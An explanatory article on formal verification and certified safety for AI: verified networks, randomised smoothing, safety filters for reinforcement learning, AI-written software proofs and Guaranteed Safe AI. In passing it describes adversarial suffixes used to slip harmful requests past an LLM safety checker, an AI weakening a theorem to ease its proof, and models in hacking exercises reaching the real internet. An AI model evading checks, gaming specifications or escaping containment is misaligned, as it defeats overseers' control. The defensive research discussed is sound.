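Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. Its recent benchmarks have ranged from ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 weights per network, to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Others include image classifiers with a few million weights and small vision transformers with fewer than 100,000. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because if the set of inputs is tiny, most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout it, even in a large network, and the verifier can treat them as linear.

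Most of the image benchmarks require only that the network's label stay the same under changes too small for a person to notice. A proof of this covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. ACAS Xu can have a more useful specification because its five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A comparable specification for detecting stop signs would need a formula that picks out all the pixel patterns that show one, and nobody has such a formula.

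A guarantee can also fail because the proof describes a slightly different system from the one deployed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that changed the answers of networks a verifier had certified as robust. The verifier had assumed exact arithmetic, but the computer rounded its results.

### Certificates from random noise

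*Randomised smoothing* ignores the layers and so works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, classify many noisy copies, and return the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability p, no change to the image can alter the answer as long as the change's Euclidean length is below

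σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is 0.5.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered image. If the change is small, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the network's answers can't differ much between them. The worst possible classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Its probability of giving the label falls to one half exactly when the change reaches the radius above, and any other classifier's probability is at least as high.

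The certificate is probabilistic because p has to be estimated from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with a separate network before classification. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the about 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet picture, alters each value by only a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, such as someone turning or repainting a sign.

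Text has no equally natural notion of a small change, but a safety checker can be certified against added words. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues consider attackers who append a meaningless string to a harmful request to get it past the checker. Their method runs the checker on the whole prompt and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if any version is flagged as harmful. If the checker flags the original request, the method will also catch that request with any ending of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. This guarantee holds for a checker of any size. However, an attacker can get around the method by rewording the request, and each additional version is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

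### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers. They then tried to prove how accurate these networks were across all possible inputs. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. A full-sized language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

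A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers, then copy whichever number gets the most attention to the output. A proof can therefore bound how much the smaller numbers affect the output instead of checking every sequence. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally gave a lower bound on accuracy, but more faithful explanations of the network improved that bound.

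The main obstacle was what the paper calls structureless errors. Each weight matrix matches the explanation only approximately, and the remainder has no pattern that could shorten the proof. The proof therefore has to assume the worst case for the remainder in every matrix, and these worst cases add up even though the actual errors mostly cancel. The problem would presumably be worse in a model with many layers.

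Two later papers extended the approach to other small tasks. Yip and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and derived bounds for a kind of layer that the first study had left out. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine permutations. Their proofs ran faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. Explanations from earlier research were not good enough to give any useful bound. But a one-line formula defines the correct answer in all these tasks, and no such formula exists for a helpful or harmless reply.

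### Filtering the actions instead

A *safety filter* checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any action it can't show to be safe. The proof covers only the filter, so the network that proposes the actions can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 1.5 metres from the stairs, it will fall whatever it does. A filter that closes off the last 4 metres of the corridor would prevent this, but the robot could never deliver to an office 3 metres from the stairs. The least restrictive filter intervenes only when the proposed action would take the robot into a state from which it might be unable to stay safe.

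Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this least restrictive filter does not reduce long-run performance when the probability of ever entering a failure state must be exactly zero. Their perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. The agent trains as usual, with the filter acting as part of its environment.

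This filter makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged. The best filtered policy is therefore as good as the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place, because the filtered environment is one of them. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

The safe learners in tables and linear models were slow because they had to find out which actions were safe. Here the filter contains that information from the start, so the difficulty is in building it. This requires finding the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, which depends on every state each action could lead to. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing this set stop working above six continuous dimensions.

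Their own tests used a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It had some violations, but fewer than two unfiltered methods. The other version simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its agent earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On one task the agent also learned faster, probably because it spent less time on trials that ended in a wall.

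### A backup policy that needs no proof

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of simulated check into a theorem for systems with up to ten state variables. Their method, PS2-RL, starts with a *certified base set*, a small region that a simple controller provably never lets the system leave. For a vehicle, this could be a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings close to driving straight down the lane.

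A neural network then learns a backup policy that brings the vehicle into the base set from as many other states as possible. The reward is β^N if the vehicle arrives safely after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero if it leaves the safe region first. The network therefore learns to bring the vehicle there safely and quickly.

Nobody has to verify this network. Before each action, the filter computes where the backup policy would take the vehicle over a fixed period. If the vehicle would stay safe and end in the base set, its current state is recoverable. The filter then works out which actions keep the vehicle in a recoverable state and picks the one closest to what the main policy proposed. A poor backup policy shrinks the set of recoverable states and makes the filter more restrictive, but not unsafe. Yun and colleagues prove that if the system starts in a recoverable state,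 it remains safe at every step, whatever the main policy proposes.

The harder of their two tests was a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. With the filter, the drone never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 episodes. With a standard method that adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour, 41% of episodes had a violation. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one, and this cut the average position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. When the researchers removed the filter after training, every episode was unsafe because the drone had learned to rely on it.

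Methods that divide the state space into a grid need about 10²⁰ points for ten variables with 100 values each. Computing one backup trajectory takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. With 4,000 variables, that would be only about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per step, a small load for a modern graphics processor.

The harder requirement is a correct model of how the system moves. The theorem of Yun and colleagues assumes that the motion is known exactly and involves no chance, and they haven't yet tested the method on real hardware. If the floor by the staircase is wet and the delivery robot can brake only half as hard, it needs 4 metres to stop, and a filter designed for 2 metres will act too late to keep it from falling. Kushwaha and Biron find that the main barrier to scaling such methods is settings with many variables or where the agent sees only part of the state. A chatbot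 has both problems. A filter for its replies would have to predict what a reader will do after reading each one, and there are no equations of motion for a reader's behaviour.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Computer programs are much easier to model than people, because a processor's manual defines what every instruction does. For decades, the obstacle to verifying programs was the labour. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 9,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the compact proofs for transformers.

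The work started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which amounts to this:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, running program P on x in machine model M ends in a normal exit.

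A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). M describes a RISC-V processor running a single thread under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of this size, far too many to test, but the theorem covers all of them, including any that an attacker might construct.

The project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. During the project, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

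Nobody needs to read 180 million lines to trust them, because a small program called a proof checker can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a language model that writes nonsense has to try again. The same approach works in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete machine-checkable proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results.

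Verification can prove much more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to verify the software library that implements encryption for the messaging app Signal. The agents proved, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

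### What cheap proofs leave open

Errors can still enter through those 26,000 lines. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the published results support it. For example, a library that decoded every image upside down would still satisfy the no-crash theorem, because it would exit normally.

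Errors can also occur below the level of the model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests of a verified compression program that found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in. The proof about the program was correct, but it didn't cover the runtime.

An AI system that writes both the theorem and the proof could also make its task easier by weakening the theorem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many ordinary program repairs change what the program is supposed to do, while a proof repair must leave the theorem unchanged. In the Signal project, a person helped guide the specifications as they were written, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean had checked against the approved version.

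For AI safety, the more serious limitation is that a language model's behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights. The program that runs the model is comparatively short, and a proof that the program never crashes would still hold if the weights were random numbers.

Verified software could still restrict what a model is able to do. In the hacking exercises where Claude models reached the real internet, a useful specification would have been that no data leaves the test network except to a fixed list of addresses. Proving this requires no definition of harm and does not depend on the model's size. But a misconfiguration had given the models access, so a proof about the network software alone would not have helped. The proof would have to cover the configuration the operators actually installed, and someone would have to check that the machines had no other connection.

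### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general version of this approach with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. PS2-RL fits this pattern, with the drone's equations of motion as the world model and the ceiling as the specification. The British research agency ARIA funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

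Andrew Dickson argues against relying on verification in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, he says, so its conclusion applies to the world only as far as the world model is accurate. In his view, the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail, and nobody can take the measurements such a model would need. He also doubts that AI will advance formal methods in time to help.

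Events have counted against that last doubt where finding proofs is concerned. The objection about world models is stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is cautious. It can contain a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction, and the guarantee holds if the truth lies within that range. For the staircase, the model could give the robot's braking only as a range of 0.5 to 1 metre per second squared, and the filter would then leave 4 metres.

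The zero-violation proofs place this same requirement on a confidence set, and the same dilemma follows. A range wide enough to guarantee that it contains the truth about human biology would probably rule out almost every action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests learning the range from data. It bounds the probability of harm using the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. But the bounds hold only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, and computing them is intractable for rich sets of hypotheses.

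Supporters also reply that a powerful AI system doesn't have to act in the world directly. It could work in isolation to design something simpler, such as a controller for an electricity grid, and only the controller would be released, after it was verified. Engineers already have good models of grids and can state the limits on voltage and frequency as inequalities. The developer would have to give up open-ended conversation, because there is no specification against which to check a persuasive or misleading answer.

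By late 2026, proof search had advanced much further than world models and specifications, the other two components. The published world models describe processors and small robots, and the specifications concern crashes, secret keys and ceilings. Both are exact because engineers designed the processors and protocols to follow written rules, or because the physics is simple. Faster proof search doesn't supply such rules for biology or for how people react to a text.
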